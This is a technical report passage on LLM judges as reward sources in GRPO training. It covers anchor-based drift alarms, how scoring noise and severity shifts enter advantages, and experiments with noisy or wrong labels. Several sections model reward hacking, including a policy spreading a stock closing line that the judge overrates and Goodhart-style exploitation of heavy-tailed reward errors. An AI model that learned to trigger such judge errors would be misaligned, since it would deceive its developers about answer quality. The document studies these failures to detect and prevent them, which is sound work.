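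Judges can also agree closely when the rating scale is working badly. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models from different developers rate social media comments on ten aspects of hate speech. On a working scale, a comment has to be more hateful to get "strongly agree" than to get "agree". The models' thresholds did not follow this order for the items on violence, genocide and dehumanization. Krippendorff's alpha between the models was still 0.758 on the violence item, which a developer might have accepted as good agreement.

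A second judge is still useful as a warning. Successive versions of one model family can shift in opposite directions, as Sunkavalli found with Claude Sonnet, so a change in only one of two judges will often cause new disagreements between them. Choosing a second judge from another developer makes a shared change less likely, but an edited rubric would still affect both judges, and a phrase that the policy has learned to exploit might mislead both.

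### An alarm based on anchors

If a judge is exactly repeatable, any changed verdict on a saved answer proves that the judge or its setup has changed. Sunkavalli used 12 essays as "identity canaries" and had every judge score them at temperature zero at the start, at a day boundary and at the end of data collection. The checks detected the withdrawal of Sonnet 4, but the withdrawal caused requests to be refused, which is much easier to notice than a silent change in scoring.

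Most judges vary from call to call, so a developer needs a method that tolerates some variation. *Who Drifted*, from June 2026, presents one for companies that monitor an AI product with a judge. When the scores fall, the company has to find out whether the product got worse or the judge changed. The method has six steps:

1. **Freeze the labels.** Before monitoring starts, people label a set of anchors, and the company keeps these answers and labels fixed.

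2. **Mix in the anchors.** At regular intervals, such as every fifth item, the current judge scores one anchor drawn at random from the set.

3. **Calculate the gap.** With the judge's score $y$ and the human label $h$ both between 0 and 1, the gap is
$$g = \frac{y - h + 1}{2}$$
It is 0.5 if the two agree, higher if the judge is more lenient and lower if the judge is stricter. The baseline, $q_0$, is the original judge's average gap over the whole set. A judge that was always a little lenient therefore doesn't count as drifting.

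4. **Multiply the evidence.** The evidence starts at 1. To look for growing leniency, each new anchor $i$ multiplies it by
$$e_i = 1 + \lambda_i\,(g_i - q_0)$$
The number $\lambda_i$ works like the size of a bet that the gap will be above the baseline. It can depend only on earlier anchors and must be small enough to keep $e_i$ from becoming negative. A second running product reverses the sign of the bracket to look for growing strictness.

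5. **Set the threshold.** With $R$ criteria and an error limit of $\alpha$, the alarm sounds when any product reaches $2R/\alpha$. If the judge hasn't changed, each factor averages 1, so the evidence has no tendency to grow. A result known as Ville's inequality then limits the chance that one product ever reaches a threshold $b$ to $1/b$. Adding up these chances for all $2R$ products gives $\alpha$.

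6. **Decide what changed.** A separate monitor looks for falling quality in the product. If the anchor alarm sounds first, or within a set number of items after the quality alarm, the verdict is that the judge changed. If the quality alarm sounds and no anchor alarm follows in that time, the verdict is that the product changed.

The waiting period in step 6 is necessary because a stricter judge can set off both alarms. Its lower scores make the product seem worse, and the quality alarm may sound before the judge has scored enough anchors to show that the judge itself has changed.

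#### Results on two datasets

The experiments used assistant answers that humans had rated on five criteria and summaries they had rated on four. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, any change started at item 300, and each condition ran 60 times. The main setup used 200 anchors, scored one anchor for every five stream items, and had an error limit of 10%.

One test replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. On the assistant answers, the method identified a judge change in all 60 runs, typically about 500 items, or 100 anchors, after the replacement. Another comparison in the same paper gives a detection rate of 97%, which suggests that two of the 60 were false alarms before the change. On the summaries, the method identified the replacement in 50 of 60 runs. With only 50 anchors, scored once every 20 items, it did so in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

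The method never mistook this replacement for a decline in the product, but that mistake was almost impossible in this test because the quality monitor responded only to falling scores and the new judge was more lenient. A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test. With a waiting period of 300 items, the method correctly identified the judge change in 110 of 120 runs on the assistant answers, compared with 91 when the period was 50 items. It was right in all 120 runs on the summaries, where the new prompt lowered scores more. (The paper's abstract gives 240 of 240, but the detailed results cover 120 runs.) In half of these runs the product had also become worse, but the rule still reports only the judge change. A company that gets this result has to check the product again once it has a judge it can trust.

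The paper also tried a common alternative, a z-test on the most recent anchors, repeated after every new one at the 5% level. When nothing had changed, it raised false alarms in 75% of the streams of assistant answers and 67% of the streams of summaries. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so even 20 independent tests would raise at least one 64% of the time. The anchor method raised false alarms in 3% of the unchanged streams.

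That rate is low partly because the experiments reused stored scores, so the original judge always gave an anchor the same score and the baseline was exact. If a judge's scores vary between calls, the baseline is only an estimate, and an error in it can slowly build up false evidence that the judge has changed. The developer should therefore score every anchor several times before the run and use the average.

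### How long the alarm takes

With one criterion and a 5% error limit, the threshold is $2 \times 1/0.05 = 40$. Suppose the judge becomes more lenient and passes an extra 10% of the anchors. Since the gap formula divides by two, the average gap rises by 0.05. With $\lambda$ fixed at 1, each anchor then multiplies the evidence by 1.05 on average. If the factor were exactly 1.05 every time, the number of anchors needed would be

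$$n = \frac{\ln 40}{\ln 1.05} = 75.6$$

The alarm would sound at the 76th anchor, which is about 760 items if one item in ten is an anchor.

Real factors vary, which slows the alarm even when their average is the same. If they alternate between 0.85 and 1.25, the average is still 1.05, but each pair multiplies the evidence by 0.85 × 1.25 = 1.0625, compared with 1.1025 for two steady factors of 1.05. The alarm then takes 122 anchors. If they alternate between 0.7 and 1.4, each pair multiplies the evidence by 0.98, so the evidence shrinks and the alarm never sounds. The method guards against this by making smaller bets when earlier gaps were noisy. It sets $\lambda$ to roughly the average past deviation from the baseline, divided by the average squared deviation.

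In the example training run, the developer hides five anchors among the 512 answers in each update. The table shows the delay in several cases.

| Situation | Threshold | Anchors needed | Updates at five anchors each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One criterion, every factor 1.05 | 40 | 76 | 16 |
| One criterion, evidence had fallen to 0.5 before the change | 40 | 90 | 18 |
| One criterion, factors alternate between 0.85 and 1.25 | 40 | 122 | 25 |
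| Ten criteria, every factor 1.05 on the one that changed | 400 | 123 | 25 |

Watching ten criteria instead of one raises the threshold tenfold but the delay by only about 60%, because the evidence grows by multiplication. Even in the fastest case, the policy trains on 8,192 scored answers before the alarm. Using 25 anchors per update would cut those 16 updates to four, but it would raise the anchors' share of the run's verdicts from about 1% to 5%.

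When the developer knows a new version is coming, a one-off comparison such as Sunkavalli's 20-essay monitor is faster. The continuous alarm is for unannounced changes.

### Adapting the method to training

The product monitor in *Who Drifted* treats the product as healthy unless its scores fall. In a reinforcement learning run, training is supposed to change the answers, so a developer can't use a shift in the average reward as an alarm. A monitor that only flags falling scores would also miss a judge that becomes more lenient, because the higher rewards would look like progress.

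The anchor alarm can stay almost the same, as long as the developer draws the anchors at random and looks for changes in both directions. In place of the product's quality alarm, the developer can compare the judge with fresh gold labels on the policy's current answers. If agreement falls, the developer should check the anchors before attributing the fall to the policy, since a change in the judge would also lower its agreement with the experts. The alarm may not have caught a small change yet, because it checks only five anchors per update. Rescoring all 500 anchors at once gives a much clearer answer and takes 5,000 verdicts, about 0.1% of the run.

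| Pattern | Likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| The anchors' scores move | Judge drift | Logs of the model version, prompt and serving software, then the full anchor set |
| Anchors are steady, but fresh labels disagree with the judge more often | Input shift, possibly reward hacking | What the wrongly accepted answers have in common |
| Anchors move and fresh labels disagree | Judge drift, perhaps with input shift as well | Whether the old judge, if still available, also disagrees with the fresh labels |
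| Only the mean reward moves | A real change in the answers, or easier or harder prompts | Answers from an earlier policy to the same prompts |
| The anchors' average is steady, but more individual verdicts flip than in the pilot | More noise, or a judge that weighs the answers differently | Repeated calls on the anchors that flipped |
| Two judges agree with each other but have both moved away from the gold labels | A change that affects both, or a shared weakness | The rubric, prompt and software that they share |

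The average gap can miss the fifth pattern. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced 3.1 Pro, the average correctness score fell by only 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two judges gave different scores on 30% of the answers. A developer should therefore also track the share of verdicts that change, and compare it with the share that changed between repeated calls in the pilot. Tracking good and bad anchors separately would also show whether the judge has become worse at telling them apart, although each comparison would then have fewer anchors.

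Fresh labels need their own tolerance, because experts also disagree with each other. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a weekly check in which at least three people label about 300 new items. The accepted range for the judge depends on how much the human raters differ that week, so a batch of hard items doesn't cause an alarm by itself. The judge stayed within the range throughout a large online trial. But a vague criterion also makes people disagree, which widens the range and lets the judge drift further before the check raises an alarm. A developer could limit this by setting a maximum width for the range in advance.

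A change confined to one topic is harder to catch. *Who Drifted* pools its anchors across topics, so a judge that became stricter only on programming questions would score only a few of them differently. Separate alarms for each topic would each have a higher threshold and fewer anchors. If one topic matters most, the developer can give it a larger share of the anchors.

Before the run, the developer can test the drift detection setup by changing the judge on purpose. Uto did this with human essay raters, asking one to become stricter each day, another to become more lenient and a third to alternate. With a language model judge, the developer could use a slightly stricter prompt or an older version of the model. If the alarm takes 200 updates to detect a change that the developer would want to catch within 20, the run needs more anchors.

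## How scoring error enters the policy update

Even at its fastest, an anchor alarm triggers only after the policy has trained on thousands of misjudged answers. GRPO uses only the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so the harm depends on how the errors are distributed among those answers. Errors that favour a particular flaw can make the policy worse even if the judge scores most answers correctly.

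### Random errors and shrinking differences

Suppose answer $i$ deserves the score $r_i$, and the judge adds a random error that averages zero, has variance $E$, and depends neither on the answer nor on the other errors. Let $Q$ be the variance of the deserved scores within the group. In a large group, the errors nearly cancel in the group's mean, but they widen the spread, so the observed scores have a variance of $Q + E$. The expected advantage is then

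$$\mathbb{E}[A_i] \approx \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sqrt{Q+E}} = z_i\,\sqrt{\frac{Q}{Q+E}}$$

Here $z_i = (r_i - \bar r)/\sqrt{Q}$ is the advantage that a judge without errors would produce. The ratio $Q/(Q+E)$ is the reliability of a single score within the group, and the expected advantage is $z_i$ times the square root of this ratio. The formula is approximate with only eight answers, because each error also affects the group's mean and standard deviation.

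Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, derive a related figure, the chance that an advantage has the right sign. For an answer one standard deviation from the mean of a group of $G$, with normally distributed errors, it is

$$P(\text{right sign}) = \Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{Q}{E}\cdot\frac{G}{G-1}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Most answers lie closer to the mean than that, so their signs are wrong more often. The table applies both formulas to a judge whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.10, with groups of eight for the sign.

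| Standard deviation of deserved scores | Factor, one score | Factor, average of four | Right sign, one score | Right sign, average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 86% | 98% |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 70% | 86% |

The judge is equally noisy in every row. As training makes the policy's answers more alike, the run moves down the table and the policy learns less from each score. Averaging four independent scores cuts the error variance to a quarter and recovers much of the lost learning, but the example run would then need 20.5 million verdicts instead of 5.1 million.

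Scoring error shrinks the signal in the advantages and also adds noise in its place. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the squared advantages in any group of eight add up to 8 unless all the scores are equal. In the bottom row of the table, with a single score per response, about 20% of that total comes from differences in quality and 80% from error. The errors push the policy in no consistent direction, so their effects partly cancel over many groups, but they still make the policy drift randomly along the way.

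*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of recommendation models, compares dividing by the group's standard deviation with dividing by the whole batch's. Batch scaling keeps advantages small in a group with nearly equal scores. In the example, observed scores have a standard deviation of 0.11 in the bottom row and 0.22 in the top row, so batch scaling would make the noisier bottom group's advantages half as large as the top group's. The variant in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, which skips the division, has the same effect. Both methods limit how far the noisiest groups can move the policy, though neither corrects the scores themselves.

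### Which shifts in severity cancel

If a judge multiplies every score in a group by the same positive number and adds a constant, the advantages stay the same. GRPO removes the constant when it subtracts the mean, and the multiplier when it divides by the standard deviation. The variant without the division removes only the constant. A judge could become steadily harsher in this way for a thousand updates without changing what the policy learns.

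Real changes in severity are rarely so uniform. A judge that becomes lenient enough to give several answers full marks erases the differences between them. A change in severity can also alter the differences between answers when verdicts are yes-or-no. In the severity model that Uto uses, a rise of 0.3 in severity lowers a borderline answer's chance of passing from 50% to 38%, but a strong answer's chance only from 95% to 92%. The gap between the two grows from 45 to 54 percentage points, and part of that change can remain in the advantages.

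Even a uniform shift in scores matters wherever the training software compares them with something outside the group. The table shows what happens if the judge lowers every score by 0.1, using the eight answers A to H with rewards from 0.9 down to 0.5.

| Use of the score | Effect of a uniform drop of 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Pass mark of 0.7, with a reward of 1 or 0 | Five answers passed before and three pass now, so the advantages of D and E go from +0.77 to −0.77 |
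| Filter that keeps answers of at least 0.8 for later training | The filter keeps one answer instead of three |
| Learned baseline, a second network that predicts the reward, as in the older method PPO | Until the network adjusts, every answer looks 0.1 worse than expected, and the update discourages some good ones |
| Choice of the checkpoint with the highest average reward | If the drop comes at update 700, an earlier and weaker version of the policy may win |
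| Switch to a new judge version inside a group | Only the answers that the new version scores lose 0.1, and they fall in the ranking |

A developer who uses plain GRPO with a graded reward can therefore tolerate some severity drift during training, but should still correct for it before filtering data or choosing a checkpoint.

### A judge that reweighs the criteria

The error from a change in how the judge weighs the criteria doesn't cancel out. For example, a judge that gives one overall mark for accuracy and plain wording might shift its implicit weights from 60/40 to 50/50.

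| | Accuracy | Plain wording | Mark at 60/40 | Mark at 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer X | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Answer Y | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.725 |

The average mark barely moves, so the reward chart looks normal, but training now favours the less accurate answer. If the weight of criterion $k$ changes by $\Delta w_k$, the score of answer $i$ changes relative to its group by

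$$\sum_k \Delta w_k\,(u_{ik} - \bar u_k)$$

where $u_{ik}$ is how well the answer meets the criterion and $\bar u_k$ is the group's average. A new weight has no effect on a criterion that all eight answers meet equally well. It has the most effect where good answers have different strengths.

The weights can also change from one call to the next. Zheng and colleagues studied this with 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people whose wishes conflicted. They produced 55 versions of each plan, changing the wording, order or layout but not the plan itself. Gemini 3 Flash, at temperature zero, gave each traveller a satisfaction score and an importance weight. It always gave identical text identical scores, so any variation came from the presentation. In one version of a plan for five people, the judge put more weight than usual on two travellers with satisfaction scores of 1 and 2, which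 alone lowered the plan's mark by 0.69 on a scale from 1 to 10.

Weight changes moved a plan's mark by an average of 2.6% of a standard deviation for two travellers and 14% for eight. About one version in 20 for eight travellers shifted by at least 38% of a standard deviation. Zheng and colleagues treat these shifts as shares of the signal that GRPO learns from, but their standard deviation measures the spread between versions of the same plan, which is itself error. The effect on training would depend on the spread between different plans for the same trip, which could be much wider.

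The mathematical argument doesn't rely on that comparison. The weights add up to 1, so raising one traveller's weight leaves less for the others. These changes cancel out if all travellers are equally satisfied, but even a small change in weights affects the score when some are very satisfied and others very dissatisfied. Averaging repeated calls still leaves the judge's usual weighting of the travellers, which may differ from the developer's.

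The weighted rubric in the example run largely avoids the problem because a program applies the weights after the judge returns its verdicts. When Zheng and colleagues recalculated the marks with equal fixed weights, the variance between versions for eight travellers fell from 0.96 to 0.72. The judge still has to do some weighing within criteria that have several parts, which is another reason to split those criteria.

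### The sign that decides the direction of learning

For a reward of 1 or 0, two error rates are enough to predict the average update, as long as errors depend only on whether an answer is good or bad. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use the *true-positive rate*, the share of good answers that the judge accepts, and the *false-positive rate*, the share of bad answers that it accepts. The difference between them is called Youden's index:

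$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

Let $g$ be the share of good answers. The average reward, $q$, and its standard deviation, $\sigma$, are

$$q = g\,\text{TPR} + (1-g)\,\text{FPR}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

A good answer earns TPR on average, and subtracting $q$ from that leaves $(1-g)J$. A bad answer earns FPR, which leaves $-gJ$. In a large group, the expected advantages are therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{good}] = \frac{(1-g)J}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{bad}] = -\frac{gJ}{\sigma}$$

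and the gap between them is $J/\sigma$. Since $\sigma$ is positive, the sign of $J$ decides the direction of learning. If $J$ is positive, good answers become more common. If it is zero, the policy has no tendency to move either way, and if it is negative, training makes bad answers more common.

Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies of faulty rewards, that a constant cancels here too. Every answer receives a base reward equal, on average, to the false-positive rate, and subtracting the group mean removes it. Good answers receive an additional $J$ on average, and only that difference trains the policy.

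For example, half of the policy's answers might be good, and the judge might accept 95% of those. The table shows what happens if the judge's false-positive rate rises from 0.10 to 0.50.

| | FPR 0.10 | FPR 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| $J$ | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Average reward, $q$ | 0.525 | 0.725 |
| Standard deviation, $\sigma$ | 0.499 | 0.447 |
| Gap in expected advantage, $J/\sigma$ | 1.70 | 1.01 |

The judge now accepts half of all bad answers, but learning continues at about 59% of its former speed (1.01/1.70). The average reward has risen from 0.525 to 0.725, which looks like progress on a training chart.

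The speed also depends on how often the policy produces each kind of answer. In the simplest version of the model, with one kind of good answer and one kind of bad,

$$\frac{dg}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,[g(1-g)]^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With the more accurate judge in the table, progress would be about 16 times slower at 95% good answers than at 50%. Slow progress late in a run is therefore no proof that the judge has deteriorated.

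#### Speed and final accuracy

The main prediction of the model in *Rate or Fate?* is that as long as $J$ stays positive, errors affect how fast the policy learns, but the share of good answers still eventually reaches 100%. Rad and colleagues tested the model with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy on Python problems, flipping test results at fixed rates. The policy solved 12.8% of problems before training. After 1,410 updates it solved 20.8% with clean rewards, 13.4% when $J$ was 0, and 0.2% when $J$ was −0.1, so the sign of $J$ mattered as predicted. The experiment was too short to show whether noisy and clean training would end up at the same accuracy. Even if they would, a developer with a fixed budget would get a worse policy from slower learning.

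The type of error also made some difference. When $J$ was 0.3, the policy reached 16.0% if all the errors were false negatives but only 14.6% if they were all false positives. Rad and colleagues connect this to how the model behaves late in training, but late progress in their model is faster *without* false negatives, which suggests the opposite result. The advantage gap, $J/\sigma$, explains the difference better, because a good answer stands out more when the judge passes very few answers. When only 12.8% of answers are good, the gap is 1.56 with false negatives alone and 0.68 with false positives alone.

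The prediction about final accuracy also assumes that training doesn't penalize the policy for moving away from a reference model. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with such a penalty, random errors lower the accuracy at which training settles, by an amount that depends on the penalty's strength. In the paper's formula, if the penalty strength is 1, a policy that starts with 50% good answers settles at about 95% with the more accurate judge in the table and 78% with the other. If the strength is 0.1, the policy settles above 99.9% with either judge.

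### When one kind of bad answer passes more often

All of these results assume that bad answers are interchangeable. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error *random* if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and *systematic* if it also depends on something else about the prompt or answer, such as a keyword. A policy can learn to cause only systematic errors.

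The formula for advantages extends to several kinds of answer. If the judge accepts answers of kind $k$ at the rate $a_k$, their expected advantage is $(a_k - q)/\sigma$. Any kind that passes more often than the average rate $q$ gets a positive advantage, even if its answers are bad.

Suppose again that the judge accepts 90% of failing answers that end with "seek help if needed" and 10% of other failing answers. Suppose also that it accepts 80% of good answers, and that half the answers are good at the start of training.

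| Kind of answer | Share at the start | Acceptance rate | Expected advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 80% | +0.66 |
| Bad, with the closing line | 2.5% | 90% | +0.86 |
| Bad, without it | 47.5% | 10% | −0.74 |

The judge passes 90% of bad answers that have the closing line but only 80% of good answers, a difference of 0.80 − 0.90 = −0.10. It still looks sound overall, with a false-positive rate of 14% and a $J$ of 0.66, because most bad answers don't yet have the line.

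Rad and colleagues discuss a simple model of selection in which each kind of answer grows in proportion to its advantage. If the acceptance rates $a_k$ are fixed, the share of each kind is proportional to its starting share times $e^{a_k \tau}$, where $\tau$ is the amount of training in arbitrary units.

| Training, $\tau$ | Good | Bad, with the closing line | Bad, without it | Average reward | $J$ |
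|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.5% | 47.5% | 0.47 | +0.66 |
| 5 | 90% | 7% | 3% | 0.79 | +0.11 |
| 10 | 88% | 12% | under 1% | 0.81 | −0.10 |
| 30 | 50% | 50% | under 1% | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| 60 | 5% | 95% | under 1% | 0.90 | −0.10 |

At first quality improves, because good answers and bad answers with the closing line both replace obvious failures. Once the obvious failures are nearly gone, good answers compete mainly with the bad answers that have the closing line, which the judge scores slightly higher. Quality then falls while the reward keeps rising. $J$ went from strongly positive to negative even though the judge never changed, so a developer who measured $J$ only in the pilot would have missed the shift.

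Whether bad answers spread depends on how often the judge accepts them compared with the alternatives. If it accepted answers with the closing line 70% of the time instead of 90%, they would spread at first but become less common once the average reward passed 0.7. The policy can also only learn ways of answering, some of which succeed more often than others. If careful reasoning gives the right result 60% of the time and a certain phrase always earns the reward, training will favour the phrase even if the judge never rejects a right answer.

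The judge's accuracy on each kind of prompt also matters, because GRPO compares answers only within a prompt. A judge with a good average $J$ can still train the policy in the wrong direction on questions about drug interactions if its verdicts on them are mostly backwards.

Gupta and Joshi find the same distinction across the literature. Random errors mostly slow learning, while false positives that the policy can learn to trigger can stop or reverse learning, sometimes after a low initial error rate. The distinction also explains some apparent contradictions. One study found that training tolerated wrong rewards on up to 40% of questions, while another found noisy labels destructive. The first study flipped rewards at random, whereas the second used wrong answers that the model itself tended to give.

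The synthesis found no established mathematical theory of exploitable errors under GRPO, so the selection model above is only an illustration and can't predict when a real run would start to go wrong. Real policies don't have a fixed list of kinds of answer, and an update that encourages one kind also affects others. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

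### Saturated judges

A judge is *saturated* when it gives nearly all of a policy's answers the same score. Suppose the reward is a single yes or no and answers are scored in groups of eight. If each answer independently has a 90% chance of passing, all eight will pass in 43% of groups. At 97%, all eight will pass in 78% of groups. Those groups provide no training signal, whether the answers are excellent or the judge accepts everything. In one experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50, and learning stalled.

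A high average reward is a poor sign of saturation. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) reports a run in which every answer scored at least 0.8 in nearly 75% of groups, but the scores were identical in only 4.56% of them. The developer should therefore track the spread of scores within each group and the share of groups in which all scores are identical.

Reliability tests can miss the problem, because a judge that gives every answer the same mark is perfectly repeatable. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that repeated scores varied least on the group of questions without a rubric, partly because the judges gave almost every answer a mark near 0.85.

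Occasional errors can make a saturated judge worse. Suppose eight answers all meet all ten criteria, and the judge gets 1% of verdicts wrong at random. The chance of at least one error in the 80 verdicts is $1 - 0.99^{80}$, or 55%. If one answer loses a criterion by mistake, GRPO gives it an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it were the only answer that had really failed. More than half of such groups would produce full-sized updates from errors alone.

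Adding artificial failures to a group doesn't show which of its real answers is best. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) analyzes what happens when a developer adds made-up answers with a reward of 0 to a group in which every real answer earned 1. With eight real answers and one artificial failure, each real answer gets an advantage of +0.35. The group now has a training signal, but it encourages all eight answers equally. Harder criteria could separate them if their quality still differs. If the judge is accepting bad answers, the developer has to fix the judge first.

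### Rare errors of enormous size

Some reward models output a number with no upper limit, which allows a different failure. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) is named after Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper treats the reward as true value plus error and examines which of the two grows when a policy seeks high rewards. This depends on the *tails* of the error, or how quickly large errors become rare. Tails are light if the probability of an error falls at least exponentially with its size, and heavy if it falls more slowly.

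When scoring errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can gain a lot of reward while barely changing. Suppose that, under the starting policy, an answer has probability $1/t^2$ of a scoring error larger than $t$. A new policy raises that probability to $10/t$ and otherwise behaves as before, so its average reward rises by at least 10. For $t$ = 1,000, answers with such errors go from one in a million to one in a hundred, and the KL divergence, the usual measure of how far a policy has moved, is only about 0.08. For $t$ = 1,000,000, it is about 0.00015. As $t$ grows, the KL penalty approaches zero, but the reward gain remains and the quality of nearly all the answers is unchanged.

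If the probability of an error above $t$ is instead $e^{-t}$, the same gain requires a KL divergence of about 10 however large $t$ is. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty lets the policy's true value grow without limit.

The independence assumption is the weakest part of the argument, as commenters objected when an early version appeared in the forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic*. One comment gives a case in which light tails aren't enough. The judge makes random errors on answers of ordinary quality but none on exceptional ones. The highest scores then go mostly to ordinary answers that the judge has overrated, and selecting for higher scores never raises average quality by more than about one standard deviation. In this case, making the judge more accurate on the best answers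 removes the benefit of seeking high scores. A later note on the post cites Cassidy Laidlaw's proof that limiting the chi-squared divergence can work where a KL limit fails. In the heavy-tailed example, the chi-squared divergence stays near 100 at every large $t$ instead of shrinking towards zero.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. The 7-billion-parameter model's scores were roughly normally distributed on text written by another language model, but were harder to interpret on random text. A bounded reward rules out the effect. The weighted rubric in the example run always gives a score between 0 and 1, so no error can exceed 1.

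GRPO's division by the standard deviation also limits the damage from one extreme score, but it shrinks the differences between the other answers' advantages. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) shows that as one answer's reward grows in a group of $G$ answers, its advantage approaches $\sqrt{G-1}$, or 2.65 in a group of eight, and the differences between the others vanish. In the earlier group of eight answers, suppose a fault in the program that reads the scores turns H's reward from 0.5 into 50. H, the worst answer, gets +2.65, while A, the best, gets −0.37, almost the same as the −0.39 for F and G. If the scale ended at 1, the worst possible error would give H +1.80, but A would still get +1.04 and F −1.23.

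Clipping scores to the valid range and rejecting any output the program can't read prevent this kind of error with almost no overhead. These checks don't stop the closing line "seek help if needed" from spreading, because that can happen without any score above 1.

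## What training experiments show about judge error

The formulas predict that random scoring errors mostly slow a policy's progress, while errors that favour one behaviour can make the policy worse. Testing this requires a training run and an evaluation of the policy that doesn't rely on the judge that trained it.

### Random flips

The best evidence that training tolerates errors comes from programming, where researchers can compute the right reward and then corrupt it by a known amount. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with GRPO on 374 short Python problems, each with three tests. They reversed some test results during training, then used correct tests to score the policy on 90 other problems. When no training results were reversed, the average score on those problems rose from 0.49 before training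 to 0.89 after about 250 steps.

When the researchers reversed every result in a random 20% of groups, the policy ended within 1 percentage point of that score. With 30% reversed, it lost 2.0 points, and with 40% it lost much more. With 20% reversed, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss may be larger than the measured one.

Reversing a whole group is an unusually mild kind of noise. It changes the sign of every advantage in the group, so at a reversal rate of $p$ the average advantage is $1-2p$ times the correct one, or 0.6 times at 20%. The policy did worse when errors affected individual answers or tests. At a rate of 10%, its best score was 0.891 with whole-group reversals, 0.864 with errors in single answers and 0.854 with errors in single tests, compared with 0.900 without errors. The single-answer and single-test scores come from only two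 runs each.

The difference makes sense because late in training, many groups contain eight correct programs. Reversing every score in such a group leaves eight equal rewards and no training signal. If each program instead has a 10% chance of a reversed score, 57% of these groups contain at least one false failure, which GRPO treats as a real difference. A judge that scores each answer in a separate call makes its random errors one answer at a time, so the larger losses from individual reversals better indicate how much those errors hurt training.

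### Wrong labels that match the policy's own mistakes

Shao and colleagues (2025) trained a maths model on labels that were supposedly all wrong, and its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, came within 5% of that of a model trained on correct labels. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of those labels and found that eight were right. Some had been counted as wrong because the answer key listed only one of several valid answers, and others because the checking program didn't recognize the same answer in another format.

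Zhu and Kang then screened the whole set with a stronger model, a maths checker and manual inspection. They found that 16.4% of the labels were correct and removed those problems, which left 12,769. The "100% wrong" data had therefore contained about 2,500 correctly labelled problems, enough for a model to learn from.

They trained the same policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for three passes through the cleaned data, or roughly 600 updates if each batch held 64 problems. They then tested it independently on competition problems with known answers. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than a policy trained on correct labels, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on the other contests. It did no better than a policy rewarded only for putting an answer in the required box.

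Contamination probably explains only part of the disagreement. In Zhu and Kang's tests, the average loss grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 with 100%. If it grew evenly, lowering the share of wrong labels from 100% to 84% would reduce the loss by about 1.5 points, but the two studies differ by about 4 points on MATH-500. Differences in training and evaluation could account for the rest. The contamination still matters because a dataset in which one "wrong" label in six is right can't be used to measure tolerance to wrong labels.

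The errors in this experiment were systematic. Each wrong label stayed attached to its problem throughout training and came from the starting model's mistakes, so the policy could easily reproduce it. The average reward was 149% higher with wrong labels than with correct ones. The policy also settled on its answers sooner and wrote responses that were 5% to 24% shorter. A judge that shares the policy's misconceptions could similarly produce high rewards for wrong answers.

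Methods for correcting noisy rewards did not fully make up for wrong labels. With half the labels wrong, the five alternatives to basic GRPO all finished 3.1 to 7.3 points behind GRPO with correct labels. One of them uses the error rate to correct the update and assumes that errors are random. The errors here were not random, and the method failed even though the researchers supplied the true rate.

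Zhu and Kang also tested human errors. They took 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset for turning plain-language questions into database queries, and found that 372 had faulty labels. They trained five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters on either the original or the corrected questions. Training on the original labels led to accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 points lower on a separately corrected test set. The study didn't use a language model judge in training, but it shows that the harm isn't limited to small models or artificial mistakes.

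#### Why random rewards can seem to work

Random rewards can appear to improve a model. Gupta and Joshi recount that they raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Most of the gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer contest, and Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse.

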